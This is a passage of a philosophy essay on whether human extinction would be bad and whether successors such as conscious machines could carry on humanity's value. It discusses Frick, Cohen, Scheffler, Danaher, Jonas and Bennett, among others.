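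Much of Frick's argument survives this objection. A forester who replaces each fallen oak wants new trees, but only as many as the forest needs. Likewise, we could have reason to create enough new people to keep humanity going, but no reason to double the population. Frick can still prefer the long history to the crowded century. But he has to accept that cherishing humanity commits us to wanting more humans, at least as replacements, and that the value he cares about lies in humanity as a whole, which those new people keep alive.

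The number of people needed to preserve humanity's final value is vague, but it may be quite small. If ten million people could keep up our sciences and arts, that value would apparently be as safe with them as with ten billion. A catastrophe that reduced us to ten million would then be terrible because of the deaths, but it would not threaten humanity's final value. This implication seems acceptable.

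More troublingly, the argument gives us a reason to create people as a means of sustaining something else. It seems fine to plant a tree to sustain a forest, but parents who told their daughter they had her for the sake of humanity would owe her an explanation. Frick could reply that parents can also have a child for her own sake, and that his argument adds to their reasons without replacing them. Still, what is good for humanity can conflict with what is good for individual people. Finneron-Burns gives the example of climate change that threatens us with extinction. We might prolong humanity's existence by giving up meat, travel and washing machines, but our own lives would be worse. She is unsure whether any value of humanity could outweigh real suffering by the people who made these sacrifices.

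Clifton, in *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?*, criticises the closely related view that postponing extinction matters because it ensures that rational activity continues. Adapting Narveson's slogan, he argues that we have reason to make people rational, not to make rational people. Teaching a child to reason is worthwhile, but if the child never exists, nobody goes without an education. Clifton also notes that a dystopia may contain more net happiness than a utopia, so utilitarians struggle to explain why losing a utopian future would matter terribly and losing a dystopian one would not. He argues that objections of this kind are even harder to answer for those who value rational activity. The subjects of a tyranny, for example, might do a great deal of careful reasoning about how to stay alive.

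Frick can reply that his reason is a reason to protect something that already exists. Not everyone who values rational activity can give this reply. Someone can think that we should not let an ancient forest die and that we have no reason to plant one in a desert. But this reply makes Frick's argument depend heavily on the fact that humanity exists, and not just on the capacities that make it worth protecting.

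### Sooner or later

Frick also needs to explain why final value should give us reason to make humanity last longer if it gives us no reason to make humanity bigger. Lenman (2002) argues in *On becoming extinct* that, from an impersonal perspective, it does not matter exactly when humanity disappears. It will disappear at some point whatever we do. A universe in which humanity lasts for half a million years and one in which it lasts for five million both contain humanity, with its languages, music and moral arguments. If we have no reason to want humanity to occupy ten times as many planets, it is hard to see from this perspective why we should want it to last ten times as long.

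One answer is that time differs from space because later generations can learn from earlier ones and correct their mistakes. A long history can therefore contain things that a short one can't, such as a proof that takes a thousand years of mathematics to reach. This is a reason to want a long history, but not an endless one. If people had discovered and made everything they ever would, further millennia of contented repetition would add only more of the same, which Frick has already said is not his aim.

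Another answer is that we should not settle the question by comparing how good the universe would be as a whole. Frick's claim is about how we should respond to a valuable thing that we live with and can save or lose. A woman whose mother is ill wants her mother to live, without asking whether the universe is better for containing someone who lived to 81 rather than 80.

This is convincing about the mother, but it brings Frick closer to Lenman than he may wish. Lenman accepts that concern for our species' survival is reasonable from a local and personal point of view, but he doubts that any grand story about humanity supports it. The daughter cares as she does because the sick woman is her mother, and a stranger has no reason to care in the same way. If our concern for humanity is like hers, it comes from our tie to humanity and not from a value that anyone could recognise. Frick would do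 better to rely on the Sphinx. A visitor with no connection to Egypt can see good reason not to let it crumble, without first deciding how many centuries it should last. If an alien visitor could see humanity in the same way, our reason to preserve it need not be merely personal, even if Lenman is right that, from an impersonal point of view, no particular date for humanity's end is better than another.

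### Keeping what we have

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a conservative bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when something of greater value could replace it. This bias would apply to the Sphinx. Cohen distinguishes valuing a thing as the particular valuable thing that it is, as a visitor can value the Sphinx, from valuing it because of its special relation to oneself, as a widow values her wedding ring.

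Part of Cohen's case rests on what it means to cherish something. A person can sensibly say that she will value her phone until a better one comes along, but not that she will cherish her dog until a better one comes along. If a thing deserves to be cherished, we have reason to regret its destruction even if something equally good replaces it. But a person who cares only about the amount of value in the world should regret the destruction only if nothing equally good replaces the thing. So if anything deserves to be cherished, it is a mistake to care only about the amount of value.

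A maximiser could answer that cherishing is a useful habit, since people look after what they cherish, but that it has no bearing on which outcomes are better. She would then have to say that an owner whose dog has been swapped for a slightly better one has nothing to regret once he gets over his habit, and few owners would agree. However, a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews stresses that Cohen's bias is not absolute, so a sufficiently large improvement could presumably justify a replacement. It is not obvious how large the improvement must be.

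Philosophers disagree about why an existing thing should have this advantage. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2022) distinguishes three explanations and favours one he calls object-affecting conservatism, a name that recalls the person-affecting view. Roughly, destroying a valuable thing is bad for that thing, but a better thing that is never made loses nothing. On this view, ending humanity to make room for superior beings would do harm, while never creating those beings would not.

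*Warrants to conserve* (2021) offers a simpler account, in which certain properties of a thing directly warrant conserving it. The account is meant to bypass the suspicion that conservatism is only a prejudice in favour of whatever happens to exist. This fits Frick's view well. Our capacities would be the reason to conserve us, but a successor with the same capacities would be a second thing worth conserving and would not remove the reason to conserve us.

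This sort of conservatism isn't specific to humans. If Neanderthals had thought like Cohen, they would have had reason to resist being replaced by *Homo sapiens*, even if we were far superior, and we would now have the same reason to preserve ourselves. If the conscious machines from the opening case had lived beside us for a thousand years, a conservative would have reason to preserve them too, and would object to replacing them with a better model.

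### A cathedral in better stone

Suppose rain is wearing away a medieval cathedral made of soft sandstone. An architect offers to pull it down and build an exact copy in granite, which will last ten times as long.

If the cathedral is valuable for its qualities, such as the height of the nave, the coloured light and the way a choir sounds under the vault, the city should accept the offer if it can afford to. The new building will have all those qualities and keep them for longer. By the same reasoning, a successor with every capacity on Frick's list would carry on what is valuable about humanity. Finneron-Burns argues that, since our species will almost certainly die out eventually, people who care only about its capacities should perhaps worry less about delaying extinction and more about making sure that something inherits those capacities before then.

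If the value lies in this particular cathedral, the architect is offering to destroy it and put up an excellent replica. Granite would make the replica more durable, but it would not make it the building that medieval masons put up. Similarly, if what matters is this particular humanity, no successor can carry on its value, however wise or happy it is. The two accounts give different verdicts on some ways of getting a new cathedral and not on others:

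| What happens to the cathedral | Comparable future for humanity | If the value lies in qualities | If the value lies in this particular thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masons replace each stone as it wears out | Our descendants slowly change into another species | It continues | It probably continues, since the thing changes without ending |
| The city pulls it down and builds a finer one | Someone ends humanity and puts better successors in its place | It continues and may increase | It is lost, and the finer replacement does not make up for it |
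| Fire destroys it and the city builds a finer one | Humanity dies out by accident and successors live on | It continues and may increase | It is lost, but the successors can have value of their own |

Cohen's view gives us reason not to let successors replace us, but no reason to think that they would be worthless if we were gone anyway. A conservative who would chain herself to the doors of an old cathedral to stop its demolition could still give money to replace it if it burned down. There would be nothing left to preserve, and a fine new cathedral would be better than an empty site.

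"This particular thing" can also be understood in more than one way. A cathedral is a building, but it is also a choir, a body of clergy and a round of services that may have gone on for eight hundred years. If the choir moves into the granite building and sings evensong there the next day, something has continued that no replica could supply. Humanity may be partly like this too. If the particular thing we value is the species *Homo sapiens*, no machine can continue it. But if it is a long conversation between generations, machines that shared our culture could take part in it. A species that developed the same capacities without ever hearing of us would be having a different conversation, even if it was just as good.

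## Do our own lives need successors to have meaning?

People who contribute to work that spans generations don't expect to see it finished. A medical researcher may know that a cure will come long after her death, if at all, and still go to work. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asks what would happen to her enthusiasm if she learned that nobody would be there to finish the job. He admits that the title is misleading, because he thinks death is final for the person who dies. By the "collective afterlife" he means that other people will go on living in this world after we die, which most of us take for granted.

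### Thirty days after your death

In Scheffler's first case, you will live out a normal life, but you know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. Scheffler thinks that most of us would be dismayed, and that few would calculate whether the end of all joy outweighed the end of all torture. Our dismay would affect our plans. Cancer research would seem less worthwhile, both because success may be decades away and because a cure is worth most if it keeps saving lives for centuries. People would also see less point in making bridges safer in earthquakes, reforming institutions, or having children who could outlive them by a month at most.

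Part of the horror in this case comes from the violent deaths of people we love. To remove that part, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which humans have become infertile and no baby has been born for more than twenty-five years. Everyone can still live to old age, but James imagines a bored and despairing population. Even sex has lost its appeal, and the British government opens "national porn shops" to revive interest in it. Scheffler assumes only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many things they now do, see less reason to do them, and care less how they turned out.

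Everyone now alive will be dead before very long, and we don't treat this as a catastrophe. Yet we would see universal infertility as one, even though it would shorten no one's life. Scheffler concludes that our selfishness has surprising limits, since in this respect the arrival of strangers who don't yet exist matters more to us than our own survival.

A more mundane explanation might be that James's characters are in shock because they grew up expecting humanity to continue. Another might be that they dread an old age with no one to look after them. Scheffler doubts that people who had always known they were the last generation would be any more confident that their lives had a point. He also finds it incredible that having enough caregiving robots would let everybody face the end of humanity calmly.

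Some things would matter just as much if humanity had no successors. A person in severe pain would still want it to stop. Friendship would probably remain as important, though friends would have fewer shared interests to sustain it. Buying a hotel in Monopoly would have as much point as before, because its only point is within the game.

### Would despair be justified?

All this is conjecture, and a novelist supplied much of the detail. Schubert and colleagues asked people how bad a catastrophe that sterilised everyone would be, but not whether it would put them off their work. Even if Scheffler has predicted our reactions correctly, people can despair without good reason. He therefore distinguishes three claims:

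- **Attitudes:** many things matter to us only while we are confident that others will live after us.
- **Value:** those things are valuable only if others really will live after us.
- **Justification:** we have good reason to care about those things only if others really will live after us.

The infertility case directly supports only the claim about attitudes. To show that we tacitly accept the other two, Scheffler imagines an all-powerful being that offers to cheer up the infertile world, either by restoring humanity's future or by handing out a drug that makes everyone falsely believe in one. Hardly anyone would think the drug just as good. So people seem to believe that the value of what they do depends on there being a future, and not merely on expecting one. Scheffler concedes that they could be wrong. He finds it implausible that they are wrong about cancer research but is less sure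 about scholarship. A historian who lost heart over his planned study of Bulgarian military history might be making a mistake, or he might have discovered something about what his work was worth all along.

In their comments on the lectures, the philosophers Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt doubted that people would lose heart in so many of their activities. Frankfurt thought that whatever we value for its own sake could still matter to us. Both also objected to the conclusion about selfishness. As Mark Johnston explains in Boston Review, if doomsday would ruin my ability to lead a worthwhile life, I have a selfish reason to hope it never comes.

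Scheffler replied that the word "egoism" matters little. In the lectures he also describes a choice between dying sooner, with humanity surviving long after you, and living longer as the only human on Earth. He would choose without hesitation to die sooner. This preference may reflect only a horror of being alone, so the philosopher Niko Kolodny suggested a variant in which humanity perishes at the moment you die in old age. Anyone who would give up years of life to prevent that isn't doing it to avoid solitude.

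Johnston also objects to the claim that later people matter "more" to us than those we love. The Big Bang was necessary for everything we care about, but it would be absurd to say it matters more to a woman than her children do. Scheffler had anticipated a similar objection that used oxygen as its example. He says that humanity's future, unlike oxygen, matters to us in its own right, and that its loss would strike us as a reason to care less about other things. This reply shows that later people matter to us, but not that they matter more than those we love.

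Johnston suggests a fairer test in which everyone you love is in a prison that bombs will destroy within the hour. You can save them, but if you do, a doomsday device will wipe out humanity once they have all died naturally. He then refines the case to remove other distortions and admits that he doesn't know how he would choose. Hiller also rejects the comparison and calls Scheffler's reasoning fallacious.

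Scheffler can give up the comparison with friends without losing much. If part of the value of what we do depends on successors, we have some reason to want them, even if they don't matter to us more than our friends do. Johnston would answer that a great deal of human joy is "self-standing". Eating, dancing, raising children, telling stories and helping someone in distress are worth doing now, whatever happens later. This seems right, but it leaves part of Scheffler's view intact. In James's world, people who met in the evenings to play string quartets would be making no mistake. Researchers who kept working on a cure for childhood leukaemia would be making one, unless they had some hope that births would resume. So despair would be justified about certain activities, but not about life as a whole.

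### Humanity must end some day

In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, the nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart. The scene is funny because the end is billions of years away. But if humanity's imminent end would make so much of what we do pointless, it is not obvious why a distant end should leave us untroubled. Scheffler suspects that we don't know how to think on such a scale. He says our peace of mind requires only that humanity survive for a healthy and indefinitely long time after us. That may explain why we are calm, but whether we should be is still an open question.

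Johnston turns Alvy's worry into an argument. Learning that humanity had a long future as placid food for aliens would not comfort us, so Scheffler ought to say that our lives have value only if some later people also have lives of value. But there will be a last generation. Its members' lives would lack value because nobody comes after them, and then so would the lives of the generation before, and so on back to us. Human history would be like a Ponzi scheme, in that our lives could have value only if it never ended.

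Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, follows the philosopher Antti Kauppinen in doubting that the troubles of a remote generation could pass all the way back to ours. To see how they could be right, suppose each generation's lives are worth 10 in themselves, plus half the value of the next generation's lives. The last generation's lives are then worth 10. Going back from there, the values are 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and they keep getting closer to 20. Nobody's life is worthless, and a generation with ten more to come loses only about a hundredth of a unit because humanity will end. Johnston's argument works only if all the value of a life depends on what comes later, and the self-standing joys he describes are a good reason to deny that.

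A drawback of this defence is that if ten further generations secure nearly all the value our lives can draw from the future, the wish for a meaningful life gives us almost no reason to want an eleventh. A fraction larger than half would give us reason to want more generations, but with any fraction below one, that reason eventually fades. Johnston similarly notes that selfish reasons might let us accept horrible global warming as long as it came after the next few generations.

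### Four reasons to care

Scheffler (2018), in *Why worry about future generations?*, relies on more than the meaning of our own lives. He leaves a place for beneficence, the wish to do good to future people because they are people, but he thinks that some of our strongest reasons come from attachments we already have. There are four kinds:

- **Reasons of interest:** many of our activities depend for their value on humanity surviving long after us.
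- **Reasons of love:** many of us love humanity, and people who love something want it to come to no harm.
- **Reasons of valuation:** we value beautiful singing, close friendships, family celebrations and good jokes, and all of these would disappear with us.
- **Reasons of reciprocity:** later people depend on us for their existence, and we depend on them for some of the value of our lives, so each side has something to offer the other.

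Interest and reciprocity both depend on the lesson of the infertility case, and both seem to weaken as generations become more remote. Love and valuation need not weaken, because someone who loves humanity, or simply wants there to be singing, can hope that humanity or singing lasts as long as possible. Scheffler (2021), in *Meaning and Value Across the Generations*, adds that such reasons can reinforce moral motives, which are often too weak to make us act on problems like climate change.

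Hilary Greaves, who reviewed the 2018 book, finds it "somewhat grotesque" to rely on reasons of interest if they are reasons of self-interest. She objects that we would then be thinking about how much better we feel about our own lives, say while cycling to work, when the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake. Scheffler rejects this reading, saying that we have an interest in later people's survival partly because they already matter to us. Greaves replies that reasons of interest then add nothing to love and valuation, which seem only to describe the fact that we care. Anyone who asks why she should worry about future generations can just as well ask why she should love humanity. Greaves thinks the better answer is that future people matter, and that we love humanity partly because we recognise this.

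Scheffler's defenders could say that love needs no such justification. A father loves his son without first establishing that his son matters from the point of view of the universe. This is a good answer for people who already love humanity, but it gives other people no reason to love it.

### Heirs who are not human

In a footnote to the lectures, Scheffler supposes that human beings are about to disappear just as a new species of nonhuman persons suddenly emerges on Earth. He thinks they might console us somewhat, depending on what they were like and how their history was related to ours, but he doubts that we would find their existence as good as the survival of our own kind. One reason is that we want to feel at home in the future, as if it were a party we had to leave early and not a gathering of strangers, and he doubts that nonhuman persons could give us that feeling.

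It isn't clear that humans in the year 3000 could make the future feel familiar to us, since they will all be strangers. In P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, people lavish attention on dolls and pets because they have no babies. A machine that had grown up among the last humans, knew their jokes and remembered them by name would be much better company than a doll, and would make the future seem more familiar than a remote human descendant could.

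In *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?*, Crocker (2021) argues that most of Scheffler's reasons depend on shared culture rather than descent. Suppose aliens kidnapped the residents of Calgary and raised their children in ignorance of everything human. Those children and their descendants would be human, and we might love them and wish them well, but they would have no part in our projects. Now suppose that other aliens crash-land in James's infertile world when its youngest people are in their seventies. These aliens are curious and learn everything they can. Soon they are debating with the old people whether Hamlet was really mad, and one is helping a man called Bob enlarge his collection of beer bottle caps. The last humans might still regret the end of their species, but much less than if their culture were ending too.

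Crocker concludes that interest, valuation and reciprocity could extend to these aliens, but that love is limited to our own species. Wallace doubts that even love depends so much on biology. He thinks the humanity we love is a species that has sustained a rich set of cultural and personal meanings. He also warns that many of our achievements, such as those in sport and art, are impressive partly because human nature limits us. If engineers removed those limits, their creations might run faster and paint better than we do, but we might not recognise what they did as the same achievement.

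### Danaher's case for artificial offspring

Danaher thinks that machines could do more for the meaning of our lives than human children can. By "artificial offspring" he means constructed beings who perceive the world and care about things much as we do, but who are free of many of our physical weaknesses. His model is Data, the android in *Star Trek* who builds himself a daughter. The argument has five steps:

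1. The collective afterlife is an important source and sustainer of meaning in our lives.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to support whatever gives our lives value and meaning.
3. So we have reason to pursue projects that make a collective afterlife more likely.
4. Artificial offspring are more likely than biological offspring to give us a collective afterlife that sustains meaning and value.
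5. So we have reason to pursue the creation of artificial offspring.

Scheffler's collective afterlife consists of human beings. Danaher changes this to "human-like" beings in his definition. He points out that in James's infertility case we grieve for strangers, and infers that we care about beings who live as we do, with similar values and projects, whatever their genes. But the case doesn't support this inference, because the people who will never be born would have been both human and like us, so we can't tell which of the two we would miss.

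Danaher offers a further test, in which the next generation will consist entirely of beings like Data, and a catastrophe will destroy them all thirty days after your death. He expects this to dismay us as much as Scheffler's original case. But anyone who shares Scheffler's doubts would already have been dismayed to hear that the next generation would contain no humans.

Step 4 depends largely on how tough the machines are. They would need no oxygen, food or water, would withstand radiation better than we do, and could live long enough to travel between the stars. So they might continue our projects after the Sun has made the Earth uninhabitable. Danaher adds that they could work tirelessly at science and art, that no woman would have to bear them, and that they need not suffer as we do. He is not sure that our lives mean less because humanity must end, but he thinks it wise to hedge against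 that possibility.

He insists that artificial offspring matter for his argument because of what they do for our lives, not for their own sake. Their durability therefore supports his argument less than it seems to. If later generations add less meaning to our lives the more distant they are, another billion years of them adds almost nothing to the meaning of a life today. Someone who loves humanity's projects and wants them to last has a better reason to value durability.

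Danaher claims only that people who want more meaningful lives have a reason to build such beings, not that we have a duty to, all things considered. Moral considerations might outweigh that reason. He also doesn't want to stop people from having children, since both kinds of offspring could live side by side.

Several of Danaher's replies to objections rely on this modesty. Artificial offspring may be a long way off, but he says that nobody alive today needs to meet one, as long as humanity is committed to the project and will probably succeed. He answers the objection that the money might do more good elsewhere by saying that we already waste plenty on trivial apps. Another worry is that unequal societies might treat the machines as servants, or that the machines might look down on us. Danaher hopes that people will judge one another by their present qualities and not by their origins,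 and he is encouraged by progress on disability rights.

Other objections concern whether the offspring would be enough like us. Our values may depend on having bodies like ours, and Scheffler himself thinks vulnerability is central to our values. Danaher answers that engineers could give machines bodies, that the love of knowledge and art doesn't depend on biology, and that machines would still have accidents and enemies. Some people doubt that machines could feel anything, and he replies that we can only infer other humans' feelings from their behaviour too. But other humans share our kind of brain and our ancestry, whereas engineers could design a machine to act as if it had feelings. Some readers will prefer to enhance human children instead. Danaher thinks that sufficiently enhanced children would be artificial offspring anyway, and that it is riskier to tamper with a body that evolution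 made than to start afresh.

He treats the danger that smarter machines might destroy us as something to weigh against the benefits, and recommends care. The danger could also undermine step 4. If trying to build beings like Data had a fair chance of producing machines that killed us and cared nothing for our projects, the attempt could give us a worse chance of a collective afterlife than having children does.

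### What could each successor carry on?

How far Scheffler's reasons extend depends on what we hope others will continue. A cure for cancer needs patients, a body of music needs listeners, a proof needs someone who can follow it, and a family line needs members.

| Successor | A cure for cancer | A body of music | A proof | A family line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species evolved from us | Yes, if they still get similar cancers | Yes, if they still enjoy it | Yes | Yes |
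| Engineered descendants | Only if they still get cancer | Yes, if they still enjoy it | Yes | Yes |
| Uploads | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if uploads count as the same people or their kin |
| Artificial minds | No | Yes, if they can enjoy it | Yes | Only by adoption |
| Uplifted animals | Perhaps, with changes | Yes, if they can enjoy it | Yes | Only by adoption |
| Later Earth species | Only if they find our records and get similar cancers | Only if they find our scores or recordings | Only if they find it, though they might prove the theorem themselves | No |
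| Aliens | No | Only if it reaches them and they can enjoy it | Only if it reaches them, though they might prove the theorem themselves | No |

Cancer research, Scheffler's leading example, is one of the hardest projects to hand on to artificial successors. Danaher admires artificial offspring for their freedom from disease, but that freedom would leave them with no use for a cure, except to treat any humans or animals still living beside them. Even if cancer ended, the researcher would not necessarily have succeeded, since human extinction would also end human cancer and she would hardly call that a success.

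Mathematicians have less reason to care who succeeds us, since almost any intelligent successor could use a proof. Aliens may well discover the same theorem without help, but then they would have only its truth in common with us, and the years somebody here spent proving it would have contributed nothing to their mathematics. For reasons of interest, it matters that successors take up our work rather than merely repeat it.

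We must also be able to count on our successors. A dying generation could have some confidence that its work would continue if machines already played our music and corrected our proofs, but only a faint hope if it had to rely on a species that might evolve in fifty million years. A composer could seal her scores in a vault for such a species, but she would have no reason to expect anyone to open it.

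## Is there a duty to keep intelligent life going, and who is it owed to?

Scheffler's reasons for caring about later generations mostly depend on what people value, such as humanity itself or the continuation of their work. These values give people reason to want successors, but it doesn't follow that anyone must provide them. For example, a composer who wants her music heard after her death has a reason to hope for successors, but her neighbour, who doesn't care for music and wants no children, does her no wrong by living as he pleases. If there is a duty to keep intelligent life going, then people who freely let it die out act wrongly. It is hard to say whom they would wrong, because the people who would have lived will never exist.

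Narveson thought that every duty must be owed to someone. McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, shows that this conflicts with Narveson's own view that it is wrong to conceive a child who would have a miserable life. If a couple respect that duty, the child never exists, so there is nobody to whom they owed it. McMahan suggests that Narveson needs a different principle, on which an act breaches a duty only if there is then someone whom it wrongs. Conceiving a miserable child can breach a duty because the child then exists and can complain, but if nobody conceives a happy child, there is no such child to complain. On this principle, letting humanity end could be wrong only if it wronged someone who exists or once existed.

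### The living

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Each objection must concern the principle's effect on an individual, and different people's objections can't be added together. In a 2017 article, Finneron-Burns applied this test to four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, bring pain or death to people now alive, and cause psychological trauma. She accepts only the last two, because someone who is never born has no standpoint from which to reject anything, and the end of civilisation is not in itself a burden on any individual. On this view, it would be gravely wrong to release a plague that killed everybody, but we would wrong no one by having no children if we all chose this freely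 and nobody suffered as a result.

We can't safely assume that nobody would suffer. If Scheffler is right about the infertile world, the last generations might despair, and contractualists can count that despair as a trauma. Suppose that nearly all adults decide against having children and a few are heartbroken at the thought of an empty world. Their grief gives them an objection, but a contractualist would have to compare it with the objection of any one woman pressed into having a child she didn't want, and hers seems much stronger. The few could have children themselves, if they were able to, but couldn't demand that others do so.

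In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) object to Finneron-Burns and Frick's shared assumption that never existing can't harm merely possible people, so they have no claim to exist. Beard and Kaczmarek argue that nothing in either philosopher's moral theory rules out such an "existential" claim.

McMahan distinguishes two readings of the person-affecting view. On the narrow reading, an act counts as worse for people only when it leaves someone who exists, now or later, worse off. On the broad reading, it also counts as worse when an alternative would have been better for people, including people who would have existed only under that alternative. The broad reading explains why the engineers were wrong to make anxious minds when they could have made contented ones. It also lets us say that ending humanity is worse for people, even if no one is left to complain.

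But if possible people have claims to exist, there are far too many of these claims. Every child a couple decides not to have would have one, and so would every contented machine that nobody builds. These claims also wouldn't require humanity to last, because fifty trillion people crowded into a single century would satisfy as many of them as the same number spread over half a million years. They would therefore give us a duty that is much more demanding than keeping intelligent life going, and that we could fulfill even if we then let intelligent life end.

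### The dead

During the siege of Leningrad, botanists at the city's plant institute starved to death while guarding a collection of seeds, rice and potatoes that they could have eaten. They were saving it for people who would plant crops after the war. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue that we would wrong people like the botanists if we ended humanity, even if everyone alive agreed to it, because our forebears gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity and our extinction would make their sacrifices less morally worthwhile.

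On this view, we owe the duty to the dead who made sacrifices for posterity. The idea that we can wrong the dead is not absurd. Most people think it wrong to slander a dead friend, or to burn the manuscript she trusted them to publish. But we never asked for these sacrifices, and a gift that nobody requested doesn't normally oblige the recipient to do anything in particular with it. Someone who gives things up for the good of posterity presumably also wants later people to live as they see fit. If the last generation would hate being parents, making them have children for her sake would be a strange way to honor her.

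Another odd implication of this account is that we may owe least to the ancestors whose work has already done the most good. Breeders have used the Leningrad collection to develop crops that millions of people have eaten, so the botanists' sacrifice was already well worth making decades ago. Extinction next century would make it less worthwhile than it might have been, but would hardly waste it. A person who goes without things today for the sake of people in 2200 would have a stronger complaint, because extinction before then would make her sacrifice pointless.

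Whether a nonhuman successor could settle such a debt for us depends on what the sacrifice was for. Machines have no use for seed potatoes, though they might look after people or animals that eat potatoes. A monk who ruined his eyes copying manuscripts would have less reason to complain if conscious machines read and loved the texts. But someone who died defending her people against invaders who meant to replace them would probably not think that talented replacements settled the debt.

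### Unfinished business

The dead also left work unfinished, and some writers think this gives us a reason to continue it even if we owe the dead nothing. Finneron-Burns finds this idea in the work of the futures researcher Bruce Tonn, who thinks it matters to preserve what humans have made and to build on it. Tonn suggests that later generations of artificial life forms might deserve the same ethical consideration as later humans, so he seems to have little reason to insist that humans do the building.

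Knutzen, who is sceptical about debts to the dead, gives the fullest account in *Unfinished Business* (2023). He starts from the idea that an early end to humanity would be regrettable because we aren't done yet. Our ancestors took about a million years to move from one kind of stone tool to the next, whereas people went from discovering cells to editing genes in a few centuries. It is hard to believe that this history is already complete.

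Knutzen separates projects that have a goal from projects that merely go on. Science aims at a systematic understanding of nature, and people can get closer to it. He thinks art has no such goal, and he repeats a story that Picasso, after visiting the painted cave at Lascaux, said we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. We can want art to continue, but it makes no sense to want it finished. Knutzen is interested in the value of completing a worthwhile project, or of getting further with it. He points out that Scheffler's wish to see valuable things carry on could be satisfied even if culture never changed again.

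Knutzen also distinguishes this value from well-being. He compares two futures in which people are equally well off on average. Humanity either lasts a long time with little cultural life, or lasts a shorter time and reaches its full cultural potential. The longer future contains more total well-being, but Knutzen finds the shorter one more meaningful. He thinks this is some reason to choose it, though he doesn't say how strong.

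Knutzen raises a good objection to his own view. If a chain of people held lights in a pattern that would look beautiful from space, but nobody ever saw it from there and the people got nothing out of taking part, the exercise would be pointless. A grand pattern of discovery over thousands of years might be just as pointless if it did no good to anyone. Knutzen replies that people can understand what science is for, care about it and find meaning in contributing to it. That seems right about science as we know it, but it is less clear that the reply applies to a future in which researchers made great discoveries that none of them enjoyed or cared about.

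In *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, Masny (2025) argues that if a history is meaningful in something like the way a life is, our meaning-based reasons to prevent extinction differ substantially from the ones Knutzen describes. One possible difference comes from Susan Wolf's remark, which Knutzen quotes, that once a life is meaningful enough, a person may have no self-interested reason to add more meaning to it. If the same is true of humanity, we might reasonably feel that we have done enough, having already worked out evolution and quantum mechanics.

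Unfinished business would in any case stop being a reason once people had finished everything worth finishing. Knutzen accepts this, because it is only one of several reasons he offers. He compares the work to a relay race that lasts many lifetimes, in which the whole team wins when the last runner crosses the line. He has human runners in mind, but understanding nature doesn't require humans. Machines that scientists had trained and entrusted with their questions could plausibly belong to the same team.

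### Jonas and the first responsibility

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought that we have a duty to continue which doesn't depend on any complainant, living or dead. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he proposed that we must never act in a way that destroys the future possibility of genuine human life. He wrote with modern technology in mind, because it had given people the power to do exactly that. One can reconstruct his reasoning in four steps:

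1. Living things have purposes, and it is better that there should be purposes in the world than that there should be none.
2. Human beings can take responsibility for vulnerable things that are in their power, and as far as we know only they can.
3. Every particular responsibility presupposes that there are beings able to bear it.
4. So our first responsibility is to make sure that such beings continue to exist.

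Jonas's model of responsibility is the newborn baby, whose helplessness gives the adults around it an obligation they never agreed to. He said that when we preserve humanity, we are responsible to the idea of Man and not to particular future people. He cared less about their happiness than about their ability to have duties of their own.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the third as it stands. Every promise presupposes someone who can keep it, but we have no duty to ensure that there will always be promisers. If nobody were left to bear responsibilities, nobody would be failing to meet them. Knutzen makes a related point about moral goals in general. We ought to see that nobody goes hungry, but this is a reason to feed any people there are, not a reason to keep humanity going so that there will be people to feed.

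A defender of Jonas could use the first two steps to argue that beings who can ask what they owe to others are valuable for their own sake. This would bring Jonas very close to Frick, and the argument would no longer depend on the supposed logic of responsibility. Or she could point out that some things would still need looking after if we were gone. A lighthouse keeper who wants to retire should find a replacement first if ships still pass. Our descendants may be the only ones who could protect other animals from the brightening Sun, so we may have a similar reason to make sure someone succeeds us. The lighthouse argument seems more promising, but it makes the duty one we owe to the animals, and it holds only if they are better off with someone looking after them.

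Jonas's imperative protects human life, so artificial bearers of responsibility would not satisfy its wording. His reasoning about responsibility seems to leave more room for them, since a machine that could truly answer for what it did to vulnerable things would keep responsibility in the world. But his earlier work on the philosophy of biology gives a deeper reason for doubt. He argued there that an organism has purposes of its own because it must keep taking in matter to go on existing, whereas a self-guided torpedo serves only the purposes of the people who built it. A machine with nothing at stake could follow moral rules without being responsible for anything. Jonas's objection would be much weaker if engineers built minds that could perish and had to work to keep themselves going.

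### Bennett's adventure

Bennett (1978), in *On maximizing happiness*, counts only the welfare of actual people, present and future. He argues that it is wrong to create someone who will be miserable, because an actual person will then be miserable. On his view, the happiness a possible person would have had gives us no reason to create her, so we have no obligation to continue humanity for the sake of future happiness.

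Yet Bennett very much wants humanity to continue. In a passage Knutzen quotes, Bennett says "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", because it has been exciting and some long endeavours aren't complete. He tentatively considers a duty to finish important business, but Knutzen reads him as finally treating his position as a personal preference that other people needn't share.

This is candid, but it leaves Bennett with little to say to a generation that has tired of the human adventure, beyond asking it to think again. He may have conceded too much. If lightning burns down a great library, people are right to regret it even though nobody failed in a duty, and someone who doesn't care is missing something. Regret at the end of humanity could likewise be correct, and not just a matter of taste, even if the last people had every right to let it end. Successors would console admirers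 of the adventure who want to know how it turns out more than those who are attached to human beings in particular.

### What could a duty ask of anyone?

Even if humanity as a whole has a duty to continue, it doesn't follow that any particular person ought to have a child. A town may need a doctor without every resident having to study medicine. Jonas made a similar distinction when he said that an individual might have a right to take her own life, but humanity never has a right to end itself.

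For a long time, the duty would require very little of potential parents. Even if every generation were a quarter smaller than the one before, eight billion people would take 23 generations, or about seven centuries, to fall to eleven million. Until then, the people who wanted children could keep humanity going without help from those who didn't. Others could contribute by making parenthood easier or by keeping the planet habitable.

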